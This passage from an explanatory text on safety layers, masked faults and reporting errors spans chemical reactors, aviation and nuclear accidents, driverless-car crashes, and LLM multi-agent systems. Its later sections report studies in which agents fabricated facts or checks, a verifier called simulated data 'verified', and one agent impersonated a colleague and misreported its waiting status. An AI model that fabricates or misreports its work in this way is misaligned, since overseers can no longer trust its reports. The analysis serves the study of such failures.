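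The new design also gives the safety layer the learned driver's estimate of where the lanes are. The car then only releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane, and it finished seven of the ten routes. In a separate test in another simulator, the safety layer sent the position of an obstacle in the car's lane to a planner, which could change lanes before emergency braking began. The car finished 29 of 39 routes in that test.

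A safety layer normally may not use information from the part it supervises. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee is lost if the safety layer uses anything upstream of the function it guards, such as a processing step that also feeds the learned obstacle detector. A fault in that step could make both the detector and the safety layer miss the same obstacle. They allow the safety layer to use lane estimates because neither the lane estimate nor the obstacle detector feeds the other.

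This definition of independence is weaker than it sounds. In their test, one neural network produces both outputs from the same cameras and LiDAR, so a single bad input might corrupt both without either feeding into the other. The proof assumes that the sensors never fail and that obstacles don't move, although Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away from the car.

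Their own formulas show what happens if the lane estimate and the obstacle detector are both wrong. Suppose the wrong lanes alone cause an accident with probability f₁ = 0.2, the missed obstacle does so with probability f₂ = 0.9 if nothing intervenes, and the wrong lanes mislead the safety layer with probability f₃ = 0.5. The probability of an accident is then

- f₁ = 0.20 with the earlier safety layer
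- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) = 0.56 with the new one
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) = 0.92 with none

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design has a guarantee in this case. Whether it is marginal depends on f₃ and on how often the two faults occur together.

Nesti and colleagues' second test system, a rover in a corridor, has a similar weakness. Its safety layer lowers the speed limit as obstacles get closer, then stops the rover until a person lets it continue. The neural network and the monitor use the same LiDAR distances, so a faulty LiDAR could give both wrong readings. The researchers also kept the safety distances at the sides short to avoid constant stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. They then simulated an attack that doubled its commands, so this limit no longer held. The rover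 still finished the course without a collision, but the safety layer's margins should not depend on the controller it guards against.

### Putting numbers on independence

Chemical engineers have a standard way to estimate the effect of a shared fault. They call a safety layer such as the reactor's trip a *safety instrumented system*. It has a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve, all separate from the equipment that controls the plant, and its fallback, in Simplex terms, is a shutdown.

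*Layer of protection analysis* estimates how often accidents will occur in spite of such systems. The analyst takes one scenario at a time from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what can go wrong. Each dangerous event that a safety layer has to stop is a *demand*. If the layers are independent, then

accidents per year = demands per year × P₁ × P₂ × …

where each P is the probability that a layer fails when a demand occurs. If the reactor has 0.1 dangerous demands a year and the trip fails once in 100 demands, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years.

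The trip's failure probability depends partly on how often engineers test it. A trip does nothing for years, so a jammed valve can go unnoticed until the next test or the next demand. If 0.02 such faults develop a year and engineers test the trip annually, each fault lasts six months on average. The trip is then out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. Testing it every six months would halve that figure.

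The multiplication fails if one fault can both cause the demand and disable the trip, which is a *common-cause failure*. Suppose the control loop and the trip share a thermometer after all. If it sticks at 80 °C, the loop stops responding to the rising temperature and the trip never acts. If 5% of demands arise in this way, the accident rate is

0.1 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.006 a year

This is about six times the original estimate, and the shared thermometer accounts for most of it.

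| Design | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| Independent trip | 0.001 |
| 5% of demands also blind the trip | 0.006 |
| The same, with a trip ten times as reliable | 0.005 |
| The same, with the original trip and an independent relief valve that fails once in 100 demands | 0.00006 |

A more reliable trip hardly helps, because it would still fail when given the wrong temperature. A separate thermometer would bring the rate back to about 0.001. A mechanical relief valve does even better here because pressure opens it directly, without a thermometer.

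An analyst should count a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself and does not share a cause of failure with the other layers. A language model that monitors the process using the control loop's thermometer therefore should not be counted when a fault in that thermometer causes the demand. A language model in the supervisory layer can also add demands, so the quality of supervision still matters. If the model sends a dangerous setpoint once every two years, demands rise from 0.1 to 0.6 a year, and the accident rate rises to 0.006 a year even with a fully independent trip.

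### The accident in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated an accident in which several protections failed together. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona.

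Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported from the NTSB's findings. The system kept changing its classification of her. According to the newsletter *Blind Spot*, the system restarted its tracking with each change, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

In principle, three safety layers could have compensated for this error. The Volvo had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, Uber's system was capable of emergency manoeuvres, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. If each failed independently once in ten demands, all three would fail together once in 1,000 demands.

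In practice, two of them were disabled. The factory braking was off whenever Uber's system was in control. According to Streetsblog, Uber said that the two systems were incompatible. Uber's developers had also disabled their own system's emergency steering and braking because it behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a video. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

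The incompatibility was a real engineering problem, because two systems that can both brake need a rule for which one takes priority. A Simplex monitor provides such a rule. Uber instead removed the independent layer and relied on a person, who received no warning until about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Even a late intervention could have reduced the harm. At 40 miles per hour, the car was about 21 m away when the system recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the speed at impact to about 10 miles per hour, or to about 22 if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond. A collision may have been unavoidable by then, in which case the car was outside the recoverable set. A switching rule built only on recoverable states doesn't cover this case, so the designer has to specify separately that the fallback should still reduce the harm as much as it can.

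Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That is the company's own estimate, but it is consistent with the fact that the original system detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact and misinterpreted it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda without experiments that proposes a Simplex layer beneath systems that use language models or VLAs. Safety rules refer to objects such as pedestrians, but sensors deliver pixels and distances. If a neural network converts the sensor data into objects, its errors can also reach the monitor. Zheng and colleagues want the network to report "unknown" when it is unsure. A monitor could then brake for anything solid in the car's path, however it is classified.

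### When the fallback does the harm

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the safety response itself caused injury. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore made the car pull over out of traffic. The pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

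Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others, but it is not safe when a person is under the car. Staying still would have been safe for her, though the car would have blocked the lane. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

The accident shows why engineers have to analyse the fallback as carefully as the monitor. If a system has several fallbacks, a mistaken diagnosis can also select the wrong one, so the choice needs its own evidence. Jäger and colleagues' robot had a similar problem on a smaller scale when its monitor selected the faster of two fallbacks. A reactor trip that closed every valve, including the one for the cooling water, could do similar harm because the reaction would keep producing heat with nothing to remove it.

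### Tool permissions in software agents

In software agents, the usual counterpart of a safety layer is a limit on which tools an agent may use. An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not delete files", is a weak limit because the language model that might make the mistake also has to interpret the instruction. *Mozi*, the drug-discovery system, enforces its limits in ordinary code. In its strict mode, meant for production, each worker agent receives only the tools for its role. The agent that searches the literature, for example, cannot start resource-intensive simulations of how molecules bind to a protein, even if it misreads its instructions.

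*Mozi* also has a permissive debugging mode that gives every worker the full set of tools. This is convenient for developers, but it creates the same danger as the switch that turned off the Volvo's braking. If someone leaves the permissive mode on in production, the protection disappears while the agents appear to work normally.

A permission is simpler than a Simplex monitor because it blocks the same actions in every state and so needs no prediction. For the same reason, it allows harmful uses of a permitted tool as well as good ones. If a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $100, fifty mistaken refunds of $90 each would all pass, for a total of $4,500. If the program also keeps a running total and blocks refunds that would take it above $1,000 a day, the agent can issue only 11 of them, or $990. This second limit depends on the system's current state, as the recoverable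 set does.

Permissions on individual agents may also fail to stop one agent's error from causing an action by another. A literature agent that cannot run simulations can still mistakenly report that one is urgently needed, and the supervisor agent may pass the request to a worker that can run it. To limit the computing time wasted this way, a designer would have to cap the total for the whole system or require a person's approval for large jobs.

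Software often has an easier fallback than a robot because a program can stop. Stopping is safe only between complete operations. An agent that stops after taking money from one account and before adding it to another leaves the records wrong. Database transactions prevent this by applying both changes or neither. A designer can extend the idea by letting the agent work on a copy of the data, which a separate program checks before the copy replaces the original. Until then, discarding the copy undoes everything. An email or a payment to an outside bank can't be undone this way, so a hard limit or a person's approval matters most for those actions.

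## Finding faults that automatic correction hides

A *masked fault* is one that persists while automatic correction keeps the controlled variables normal. A safety layer intervenes only when the system nears a limit, and by then the fault may have been growing for months. The other layers often don't detect it any earlier, because a working control loop removes the deviation they monitor.

### How feedback moves the evidence

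Integral action returns the reactor to 80 °C after a lasting disturbance, so only the valve position stays changed. Chiang and Braatz (2002) point out in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics* that this correction makes the fault hard for a diagnostic program to identify, because many variables deviate only briefly.

The fouled reactor shows how much a normal temperature can hide. Suppose the heat removed at 80 °C is proportional to the valve opening v and to the effectiveness η of the cooling surfaces, which is 1 when they are clean. The clean reactor needs an opening of 40%, so a fouled one needs

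v = 40% / η

A fully open valve removes 1/v times as much heat as the valve does at its present opening. The loop can therefore absorb a fractional rise in heat of up to 1/v − 1.

| Cooling effectiveness | Temperature | Valve opening | Largest rise in heat the loop can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 °C | 40% | 150% |
| 80% | 80 °C | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 80 °C | 67% | 50% |
| 45% | 80 °C | 89% | 12.5% |
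| 40% | 80 °C | 100% | 0% |

At 45% effectiveness, a batch that gives off 10% more heat moves the valve to 98%, and the temperature still returns to 80 °C. A batch that gives off 15% more would need an opening of 102%, so the reactor starts to warm. If the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C, the first extra degree adds about 7% to the heat produced and less than 2% to the heat removed, and the temperature climbs until the trip shuts the reaction down at 95 °C. If the heat produced didn't depend on temperature, the reactor would settle harmlessly at 81.3 °C, because a hotter reactor loses more heat to cooling water at 20 °C.

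The valve position is also a weak sign of a fault at first. The valve opens by only 10 percentage points when effectiveness falls from 100% to 80%, but by 33 points when it falls from 60% to 40%.

### Fault 5 in the Tennessee Eastman process

The Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant on which Ricker compared PID loops with MPC, is also a standard test for fault detection. It has 41 measurements, 11 manipulated variables and 21 predefined faults. In fault 5, the cooling water entering the condenser suddenly becomes warmer.

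*Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Paiva and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault in which about 32 variables oscillate at first. After about 10 hours, all 41 measurements are back to normal, and only the flow of cooling water to the condenser remains unusually high.

The table compares five detection methods by the share of readings that raised an alarm in the 40 hours after the fault began. Four use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes how a plant's variables normally vary together. The *dynamic* versions also include the previous reading of each variable. The *reduced* versions keep only the strongest patterns of variation, while the *full* versions keep them all. The fifth method is a neural network that predicts the next reading of every variable, with a range of uncertainty, and raises an alarm when the actual readings fall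 too far outside that range.

| Method | Normal operation | Fault 5 | Faults 3, 9 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced PCA | 5.0% | 32.6% | 7.0% to 10.6% |
| Reduced dynamic PCA | 5.0% | 34.5% | 6.1% to 11.1% |
| Full PCA | 4.9% | 100% | 15.3% to 26.9% |
| Full dynamic PCA | 5.0% | 100% | 21.4% to 36.6% |
| Neural network | 4.8% | 100% | 5.0% to 7.1% |

The reduced methods stop detecting the fault. Their results are close to 29%, the share of readings an alarm would cover if it sounded throughout the first 10 hours and then only at the false-alarm rate of 5%. An operator could easily conclude that the trouble had passed. The full methods and the neural network keep the alarm on because they still detect the unusual coolant flow.

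Chiang and Braatz also kept the alarm on with two simpler methods. One compares each variable's recent average, range and distribution with its history, and missed 0.6% of the readings after fault 5. The other tests whether pairs of variables, such as a valve's position and the flow through it, still vary together as usual, and missed none of the readings.

The last column of the table is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues classify faults 3, 9 and 15 as disturbances that the control system handles by itself, so they count a low alarm rate as a success. They argue that operators lose confidence in a method that often alerts them when no action is needed. Chiang and Braatz call the same three faults unobservable. Their two methods combined missed 75% to 89% of the readings, and they also report an average that excludes these faults. But fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling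 water, and a maintenance engineer would want to know about it before the plant needs that valve to move, even though an operator may have nothing to do about it today.

### China Airlines flight 006

Fouling can take months to use up a valve's range, but the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes a fault that used up an autopilot's range in about a minute. On 19 February 1985, flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. Its outer right engine failed to regain thrust after a routine throttle change and stopped at 10:12:42.

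With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, which raises the right wing. The autopilot could turn the wheel by at most 22.9° and had no control over the rudder, the tail surface that pilots normally use to counter uneven thrust.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
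| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The bank changed by only about 1° while the wheel moved from 7° to its limit. Fifteen seconds later, the autopilot had already lost control of the roll, but the wings were exactly level, which looked better than before.

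The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. He could have seen the wheel turning, but he did not regularly scan it and did not have his hands on it. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, which removed the remaining correction. It then turned as far as 59° to the right, in the direction of the roll. The aircraft rolled through a full circle and fell to about 9,500 feet before the captain steadied it, once he could see the horizon again below the clouds. Two people were seriously injured.

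The captain's training manual described a procedure that would have prevented this. After an engine failure, the pilot should adjust the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. Valve position control applies the same idea to a reactor. A second actuator takes over the lasting load so that the first has room to move again.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It made no recommendations in the report.

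### The supervisor who has to take over

Two years before the flight, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people who rarely control a process get out of practice, and they know less about its current state than someone who has been controlling it. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by counteracting its effects, so that people don't notice the trend until it is beyond control.

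Later research on airliners found the same pattern. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter report that pilots described cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". It may compensate for engine trouble or ice on the wings without any sign of difficulty until it nears its limit. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, in what Woods and Sarter call a "bumpy transfer of control", and the aircraft may swing far off course.

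They regard such accidents as failures of coordination between people and machines, and object to blaming either the crew or the automation alone. This view fits flight 006 better than the NTSB's statement of cause. For 76 seconds after the engine stopped, the autopilot kept the captain's attitude instrument looking almost normal. For the next 52 seconds the instrument showed a growing bank to the right, and he missed it. Closer attention would have helped in the second period, but in the first he needed information that the instrument didn't show.

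A person who takes over from the automation has to make the same correction, so they need to know how large it was. If an operator switched the fouled reactor to manual control and set the valve to its usual 40%, the cooling would remove only 45% of the heat. Plant controllers commonly prevent this sudden drop in cooling by starting manual control at the last automatic valve position, but an operator who doesn't know why the valve is at 89% may still move it back towards 40%.

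### Monitoring effort and remaining margin

The most direct remedy is to report how much correction the automation is applying. Woods and Sarter compare the automation to a human colleague, who would mention that the aircraft was getting hard to keep level. They recommend displays that show when automation is having trouble, taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority.

On flight 006, an alert set at 80% of the autopilot's range, or 18.3° of wheel, would have sounded by 10:13:10, 33 seconds before the wheel reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. He might not have responded correctly, and the same alert might sound needlessly in turbulence.

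Woods and Sarter consider a single threshold too crude because designers often set it too early or too late. They prefer feedback that escalates gradually. For the reactor, suppose that fouling reduces cooling effectiveness by one percentage point a week:

| Valve opening | Heat the loop can still absorb | Time until the valve is fully open | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 50% more | 20 weeks | Include the trend in the hourly report |
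| 80% | 25% more | 10 weeks | Schedule cleaning |
| 90% | 11% more | 4 weeks | Limit the feed rate |

The time estimates cover only the fouling. A batch that gave off 15% more heat would immediately saturate a valve already at 90%, so the designer also has to compare the remaining margin with the largest disturbance the plant may encounter. Woods and Sarter warn that adding a separate alarm for every such problem gives crews more data but makes it harder for them to pick out what matters. Their recommendations are targets for designers to try out with crews, and they report no test of a finished display.

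A software agent's effort can also be measured, for example by counting its attempts at a task. Suppose an agent may try a database query up to five times, and each attempt fails independently with probability p. If p rises from 10% to 50%, the share of queries that eventually succeed falls only from 99.999% to 96.9%, but the average number of attempts rises from 1.1 to 1.9, which is much easier to notice. An orchestrator that receives only the results would miss most of this change, so the subagent should also report its number of attempts.

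Effort alone does not identify the cause. A valve at 60% could mean that a clean reactor is producing 50% more heat than usual, or that a reactor producing normal heat has lost a third of its cooling effectiveness. A model can distinguish these cases by calculating the expected opening from the feed rate. If it predicts 60% and the valve is at 89%, the estimated effectiveness is 60/89, or 67%.

The estimate depends on the model's accuracy. Warmer cooling water would look like fouling if the model left out the water temperature. Also, if engineers regularly refit the model to recent data, the fouled reactor will gradually become its baseline for normal operation.

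Deviation from normal operation can also be mistaken for a measure of safety. Sun and colleagues interpret the small remaining deviation in the condenser's coolant flow after fault 5 as a sign that the disturbance is no longer critical. That conclusion also requires knowing how far the flow is from its maximum. If an actuator normally works close to its limit, a small deviation may use up most of its margin.

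### Small test signals

An engineer can also disturb the plant slightly and measure how it responds. Suppose the reactor's valve briefly opens by another 2 percentage points. With clean surfaces, this removes extra heat equal to 5% of the normal load. With fouled surfaces at 45% effectiveness, it removes only 2.25%, so the temperature at first falls less than half as fast. If the valve were at 89% because the reaction was producing more heat, the extra opening would still remove the full 5%. The test can therefore distinguish fouling from a heavier load without measuring the load.

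Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, tried a more elaborate version on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. They added a small, randomly switching signal to the setpoint for purge gas, which the plant releases to prevent a build-up of by-products. They avoided varying the temperature because that could set off a runaway reaction. They then recorded how the reactor pressure, the reactor's cooling valve and the composition of the product responded.

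In one condition, the plant lost its supply of a raw material. The pressure and cooling valve responses each stayed within the range that covers 95% of normal behaviour, but a statistical test on all three responses together distinguished the faulty runs from normal ones. This supports looking at variables jointly. However, a plant that measures its feeds could find this fault without a test signal, since in Chiang and Braatz's data it reduced the feed flow to zero and opened the feed valve fully.

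In another condition, the reactor's cooling water arrived warmer, and the controller compensated by opening the cooling valve further. The test found no difference from normal operation. Lippi and colleagues count this as a false alarm avoided, since the plant still responded to the signal in the same way. But the valve now had less room to open further, and an engineer who relied on the test alone would have missed this.

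The method is also slow. It compared ten runs of ten hours for each condition, and the researchers had to define the conditions beforehand. They describe it as an offline test, for example to check whether a plant behaves differently after a modification, not as a continuous alarm.

### Early-warning statistics

Ordinary fluctuations can provide similar information without a test signal. As a system approaches instability, it usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. In a simple model, each reading's deviation x from the average depends on the one before:

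x_next = a · x + random noise

After five readings, a disturbance has shrunk to 3% of its original size if a = 0.5, but only to 59% if a = 0.9. If a = 1, it does not shrink at all. An engineer can estimate a from the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each reading resembles the previous one.

If the reactor's temperature fluctuates in this way and the thermometer takes a reading every minute, a is 0.67 when the loop has its usual time constant of 2.5 minutes. Fouling that cuts the valve's effect to 45% lengthens the time constant to 5.6 minutes and raises a to 0.84, while the average temperature stays at 80 °C. The hourly supervisor could not detect this change from its own readings, because the fluctuations die away within an hour in both cases. The direct-control layer would have to calculate the statistic and pass it to the supervisor.

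In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in 247 flights of a four-rotor drone with 0%, 10% or 15% of a propeller blade removed. With 10% missing, the drone followed nearly the same path as an undamaged one. With 15% missing, it sometimes lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently.

The autocorrelation was calculated from the rotor speeds, which the controller varies to keep the drone on course. A value from flights with 15% damage was higher than one from undamaged flights 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if damage made no difference. At 10% damage the figure was 59%, so the clearer warning came at 15%, when the drone was already losing control occasionally.

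Van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic doesn't show what caused a change or how close the system is to losing control. It also requires a record of the same machine in good condition. If the machine was already close to instability when engineers made that record, it could fail before the statistic changed noticeably. In the reactor, a rise from 0.67 to 0.84 could also come from slower controller tuning, so the supervisor should first check the valve position and any recent changes to the controller.

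## Finding errors lost in reports between layers

A supervisor can use a valve's position to find a masked fault only if the report gives the real position. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open when it should have closed after the pressure fell. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam. More than two hours passed before they closed a backup valve.

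The misleading instrument was a light on a control panel. The President's Commission on the accident found that the plant had added it after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close the valve. In the textbook's scheme of layers, *tell* should build its report from what comes up from below. Here the report came from the output of *command*, so the light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

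Other readings pointed to the leak. An article by BTW Media lists hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the reactor building, a sump filling with water and falling coolant pressure. No instrument combined them into a direct reading of the valve's position or the remaining coolant. The operators relied instead on the rising water level in one tank, the pressuriser. Their training stressed that this tank should not fill completely, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant.

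### Three kinds of loss

Reports between layers can lose an error in at least three ways, which the cooled reactor of the running example can illustrate:

- *A command reported as an outcome.* The controller orders the coolant valve to open to 90% and reports 90%, but the valve has jammed at 60%.
- *A summary that omits the failure.* A cooling pump stops and a standby pump replaces it, but the hourly report gives only the average temperature, 80 °C.
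- *A report that is ignored.* The report includes a valve opening of 90%, and the supervisor sends the same setpoint as before.

A position sensor would expose the jammed valve, and a fuller report would expose the pump failure. Neither would help when a supervisor ignores a report, because the supervisor already has the information. At Three Mile Island, the light indicated the command sent to the valve rather than its actual position, and the operators then failed to act on the readings that contradicted the light.

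Software agents make the same mistake with messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, then sent the question to someone else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. It treated its record of sending a message as proof that Alex had received the question.

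### One agent against an orchestrator with subagents

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured how much a boundary between agents reduces accuracy in web search. Each request was for several unrelated facts: the publication years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates, the growth rates of four economies or the launch years of four products. Half of the conditions used facts from before the models' training cutoff, the date their training data ends, and the other half used facts from 2025 and 2026, which the models had to look up.

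The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, a model worked without tools. In the second, it searched the web itself. In the third, it acted as an orchestrator that could not search and had to send each item to a subagent that could. In the fourth, optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory. Orchestrator and subagents ran on the same model. Each subagent started with an empty context and returned only its final answer to the orchestrator.

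| Arrangement | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

These are averages over four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Before the cutoff, forced delegation made no difference on average. After it, the single agent did clearly better, even though each request consisted of independent parts, which is normally the best reason to split a task. Accuracy does not measure any time saved by parallel work. The requests were also short, so the single agent's context may not have grown long enough to do the most harm.

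The effect of forced delegation varied widely between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 0.89 to 0.35 with forced delegation. Without that one combination of model and dataset, the average loss would be about 6 points instead of 9. Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions, by up to 25 points. Across all 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and equally well in one. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may delegate better.

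### Where the delegated searches went wrong

Some errors began in the instructions given to a subagent. When asked for the year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, and nothing in its report showed that it had been given the wrong question.

Orchestrators often added such details, and for recent books the details were usually wrong. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified the kind of work, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% for recent ones. As a single agent, it was right 91% and 63% of the time. A single agent that starts with a wrong guess still has the original request and the search results in the same context, so it is more likely to notice the conflict. The errors are partly due to the requests, which appear to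 have listed titles without saying they were books.

Other errors never reached the orchestrator. When a website refused access, the single agent received the error message and could try another source, but a subagent that received the same message did not always report it. In one case, an orchestrator told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent did not report the block, and the orchestrator repeated the request, which failed for the same reason.

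On items where a site refused access, the single agent was still right about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for forced delegation and 52% for optional delegation. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that the missing error messages contributed to this gap. The comparison was not controlled, because each agent chose its own pages and the affected items may have differed in difficulty. The search limits may also have contributed. A single agent with five books could make ten searches and use most of them on the hardest title, while each subagent could make only two. The orchestrator could ask again, but a new subagent started from scratch.

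Orchestrators sometimes rejected correct answers. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* appeared in 2016, but the orchestrator put the year at 2022 and rejected the answer as wrong. Orchestrators openly challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, which is far too few to explain a loss of 9 points.

Far more often, they sent the same task out again without comment, after 6.4% of correct answers on older facts and 8.8% on recent ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks on older growth rates, but its accuracy there was at least 0.97, so the repetition added work without reducing accuracy.

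Making delegation optional added another source of error, because orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory. A model that cannot tell which facts it is missing will not delegate when it needs to. One orchestrator recalled the wrong year for a 2018 novel, though it had looked up the year correctly when forced to delegate.

### Why asking for failure reports helped little

The obvious fix is to tell subagents to report their failures. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to list the address of every page they could not open, then repeated the test on recent growth rates.

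| Model and arrangement | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 improved slightly, but not enough to close its gap, and gpt-oss-120b got slightly worse. The instruction may have had no effect, since each figure comes from only 30 requests and three of the four new scores are within the margin of error of the old ones.

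One likely reason is that a failure report is useful only if the orchestrator can act on it. This orchestrator could not search, so it had to turn the report into a new request for another subagent. That subagent would not know about the earlier attempt unless the orchestrator described it. The instruction also did not address wrong details in the request.

Stojanovska and colleagues doubt that other simple rules would work better. A rule against adding details would have prevented the mix-up between the song and the novel, but in another case the orchestrator's correct guess at an author helped the subagent find the right book. A rule to accept every answer would have kept the correct year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, but it would also let through wrong answers about books that share a title. Sending the orchestrator everything the subagent read would restore the lost information, but it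 would also bring back the long context that delegation was supposed to avoid.

### Evidence that no agent acted on

Wang and colleagues studied what happens to contrary evidence once it is in the system. They took 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. For each run, they recorded where the first relevant error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it before the failure, and how the agents responded.

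In the 88 runs from the larger collection, errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the wrong result followed a median of 5.5 steps later. The most common origin, in 42% of the 95 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out.

In 68 runs, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed.

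| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| There was none before the failure | 27 |
| It reached an agent, which never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| It reached no agent | 1 |

In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), at least one agent had the evidence but no agent acted on it. In one of these runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In the 41 silent cases, a subagent may have left the evidence out of its report, or an orchestrator may have received it and ignored it. The published counts do not separate these two faults.

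Noticing a problem was not enough to fix it either. An error was flagged in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by replanning or trying again. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief, so the agents returned to the same loop in a different form.

These figures cover only failed runs, so they do not show how often successful runs also contain ignored contrary evidence. If it is nearly as common in successful runs, it does little to explain why runs fail. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no check of whether it agreed with human annotators on the same questions. Because Claude read each failed run as a whole, it may also have recognised contrary evidence that would have looked ambiguous during the run.

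The model's results can be partly compared with human judgement, because people had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs from the larger collection. The model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of these runs. Its starting point was earlier than theirs in 37 runs, which is consistent with its instructions to find the first cause, and later in 11.

The most reliable finding comes from a simple text search of the larger collection, so it does not depend on the annotator. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. Like the valve light, these final answers were reports that were not based on any measurement.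 A crash should produce a different kind of message from a completed task, so that no one can mistake one for the other.

### What failure labels show

Many developers sort such failures with MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Its labels, such as "step repetition" and "incorrect verification", cover problems with the task specification, coordination between agents and verification of the result. These labels describe the visible symptom, but the repair depends on the cause.

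Wang and colleagues labeled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification" and traced the errors to five origins: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. The verifier would have needed the source of the claim to catch a fabrication and the user's original request to catch a corrupted handoff. A team that responded to the label by adding another verifier with the same inputs would probably miss both kinds of error.

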